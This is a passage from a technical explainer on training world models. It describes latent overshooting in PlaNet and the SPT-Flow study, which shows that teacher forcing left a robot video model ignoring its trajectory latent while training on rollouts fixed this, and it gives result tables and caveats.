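Drafting text from the state provides a rougher test on real language. The small network drafts several tokens from a single state, without the history, and the transformer then checks the whole draft at once. After two-step training, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens on Wikipedia text and 2.83 on code, not counting the first token, which comes from the transformer. Text generation was up to 3.3 times as fast as usual. The state must therefore hold enough information to continue for a few tokens. But the next few words usually depend on recent text, so the test doesn't show that the state would still contain the key after a long walk in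 the corridor.

### Taking away the true intermediate states

Even in NextLat's multi-step loss, $f$ receives the true token at every step. Other methods train the model on rollouts during which it receives no true observations.

PlaNet's latent overshooting is an early form of this. PlaNet normally learns to predict the next code from a state that includes the latest real image. With latent overshooting, it also predicts codes several steps ahead without seeing the intervening images, and a KL loss compares each prediction with the encoder's distribution once the encoder has seen the image. For predictions more than one step ahead, Hafner and colleagues stop the gradient into the encoder's distribution, so that the loss moves the predictions towards codes based on real images without moving those codes towards the predictions. PlaNet has no bypass to close, so here the loss serves to make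 one-step and multi-step predictions agree.

*SPT-FLOW* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts to make a model depend on a latent that it had ignored. It starts from ODEWorld, which predicts how a robot arm will carry out a written instruction. ODEWorld represents each video frame by a vector $z$ and learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which $z$ changes. It follows this velocity from the first frame to the end of the task.

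For a given first frame and instruction, ODEWorld predicts only one course of events. If the instruction is to put two pots on the stove, the robot may move either pot first. When the inputs don't determine which, a model trained with squared error tends to predict an average of the two, which may match neither. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a trajectory latent $\epsilon$, a random vector that stays fixed throughout a prediction and could represent the choice of pot. During training, an encoder infers $\epsilon$ from the recorded demonstration, while in use the model draws it from a learned prior.

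#### Why the latent was redundant

Their first version used teacher forcing. At a random time $\tau$, the velocity network $v$ received the true vector $z^*_\tau$ from the demonstration and had to predict the true velocity $\dot z^*_\tau$:

$$\big\| v(z_0, z^*_\tau, g, \epsilon, \tau) - \dot z^*_\tau \big\|^2,$$

where $z_0$ represents the first frame and $g$ the instruction. If the left pot is already on the stove in $z^*_\tau$, the network can see which pot went first and doesn't need $\epsilon$ to tell it. In use, the true vector isn't available, and nothing has trained the network to get the choice from $\epsilon$.

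Lyu and colleagues say that the demonstrated state *can* make the latent redundant. In this version it always does, because the encoder read only $z_0$, $z^*_\tau$, $g$ and $\tau$, which are exactly the network's other inputs, so $\epsilon$ could give the network no new information. The situation is the same as in a leaky world model whose state comes from a history that the decoder can read, with an added KL penalty.

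When the researchers drew ten values of $\epsilon$ and kept the best prediction, it was closer to the recording than ODEWorld's single prediction. This doesn't show that the latent helped, because ten different guesses will usually include a better one even if the differences between them are arbitrary. Lyu and colleagues call this apparent help from the latent "decorative latent conditioning".

Two tests exposed it. Posterior specificity measures how much the encoder's mean varies between demonstrations, relative to the spread of the prior. In the swap test, the model predicts a demonstration twice, once with that demonstration's latent and once with the latent from an unrelated demonstration. The table gives image accuracy as PSNR in decibels, where higher is better and each 1 dB increase means about 21% less squared error.

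| Training | Specificity | PSNR with own latent | PSNR with swapped latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.007–0.012 | 17.34 | 17.34 |
| Rollouts | 0.306–0.376 | 18.96 | 17.91 |

Raising the KL weight gradually, reducing it to a third, or allowing four times as many free bits left the teacher-forced model's specificity at 0.027 or below. This is expected if the latent had nothing to add, however small the KL penalty.

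#### Matching whole rollouts

SPT-Flow, the proposed replacement, gives the encoder four states from the demonstration and samples one $\epsilon$ from the result. The model then runs from $z_0$ to the end without any true intermediate state, and training compares its predictions $\hat z$ with the demonstration at those four times:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big\|\hat z(\tau_i; \epsilon) - z^*_i\big\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

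Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is the prior. Apart from the first frame and the instruction, $\epsilon$ is now the only source of information about what happened in the demonstration. For example, if the robot moved the left pot first, that information is available to the model only through the latent.

Lyu and colleagues trained on 4,500 simulated demonstrations of 100 tasks and tested on 250 others from the same tasks. To separate the effect of rollouts from that of the latent, they also trained a model on rollouts with $\epsilon$ fixed at zero. These are averages over three training runs, in decibels:

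| Model | Middle frame, best of 10 | Middle frame, mean | Final frame, best of 10 | Final frame, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODEWorld | 17.81 | 17.81 | 15.98 | 15.98 |
| Latent, teacher forcing | 18.22 | 17.86 | 16.20 | 15.87 |
| Rollouts, latent fixed at zero | 19.33 | 19.02 | 18.18 | 17.77 |
| SPT-Flow | 19.82 | 18.85 | 18.42 | 17.29 |

Most of the improvement comes from the rollouts. The trained latent adds up to half a decibel to the best of ten predictions but makes the average prediction worse, by about the same amount at the final frame. That trade-off is reasonable for a planner that considers several possible futures, but not for one that relies on a single prediction. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the researchers tested the model with the fixed latent on random values of $\epsilon$ that were absent from its training.

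With twice the training, SPT-Flow's lead over ODEWorld at the middle frame fell from 2.0 to 1.1 dB, and rollouts without a trained latent accounted for 0.9 dB of the remaining lead. The comparisons match training steps, not computing time, and a rollout takes more computation per step than a single velocity prediction.

#### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Lyu and colleagues tested their explanation by putting true states back into the rollout while keeping the same encoder. Specificity was 0.236 when the model received the true state at all four times, 0.298 when it received every other true state, and 0.332 when it received none. This fits the idea that true states reduce the need for the latent.

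In the swap test, however, using the right latent improved accuracy by 1.07, 0.97 and 1.05 dB in these three cases, compared with zero under teacher forcing. So the model used its latent about as much when given true states at all four times as when given none. The first two figures come from single runs, which could hide a moderate difference, but not one as large as the drop to zero.

All three rollout versions have an encoder that reads later parts of the demonstration, which the teacher-forced version lacks. A small experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They generated paths that start and end at the same two points but follow either an upper or a lower arc. The model predicted the line halfway between the arcs when it had no latent, but recovered both arcs when it had one, under teacher forcing as well as under rollouts. In the teacher-forced model, replacing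 a path's latent with that of another path raised the error from 0.016 to 0.38, so the model was using the latent.

In this experiment the teacher-forced encoder read the whole path. The two arcs nearly overlap near the starting point, so the current position doesn't show which one the path will follow, but the latent can. The robot model's teacher-forced encoder had no such advance information. Lyu and colleagues note that neglect isn't inevitable under teacher forcing, and that they didn't train a teacher-forced robot model with the fuller encoder. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the neglect came from the true states and how much from an encoder that added no new information.

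It is also unclear what SPT-Flow's latent represents. The swapped latents came from unrelated demonstrations, so they may have differed in task, scene or timing as well as in the choice the robot made. The latent's benefit was hardly correlated with how much the demonstrations of a task varied (correlations of 0.005 at the middle frame and 0.115 at the end). Swapping latents between two demonstrations that share a first frame and instruction but handle the pots in different orders would show whether the latent controls the order.

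Training on rollouts didn't always make the model use its latent. When Lyu and colleagues halved the batch size from 16 to 8, specificity fell to 0.005 or less in both runs, and all the sampled futures were the same.
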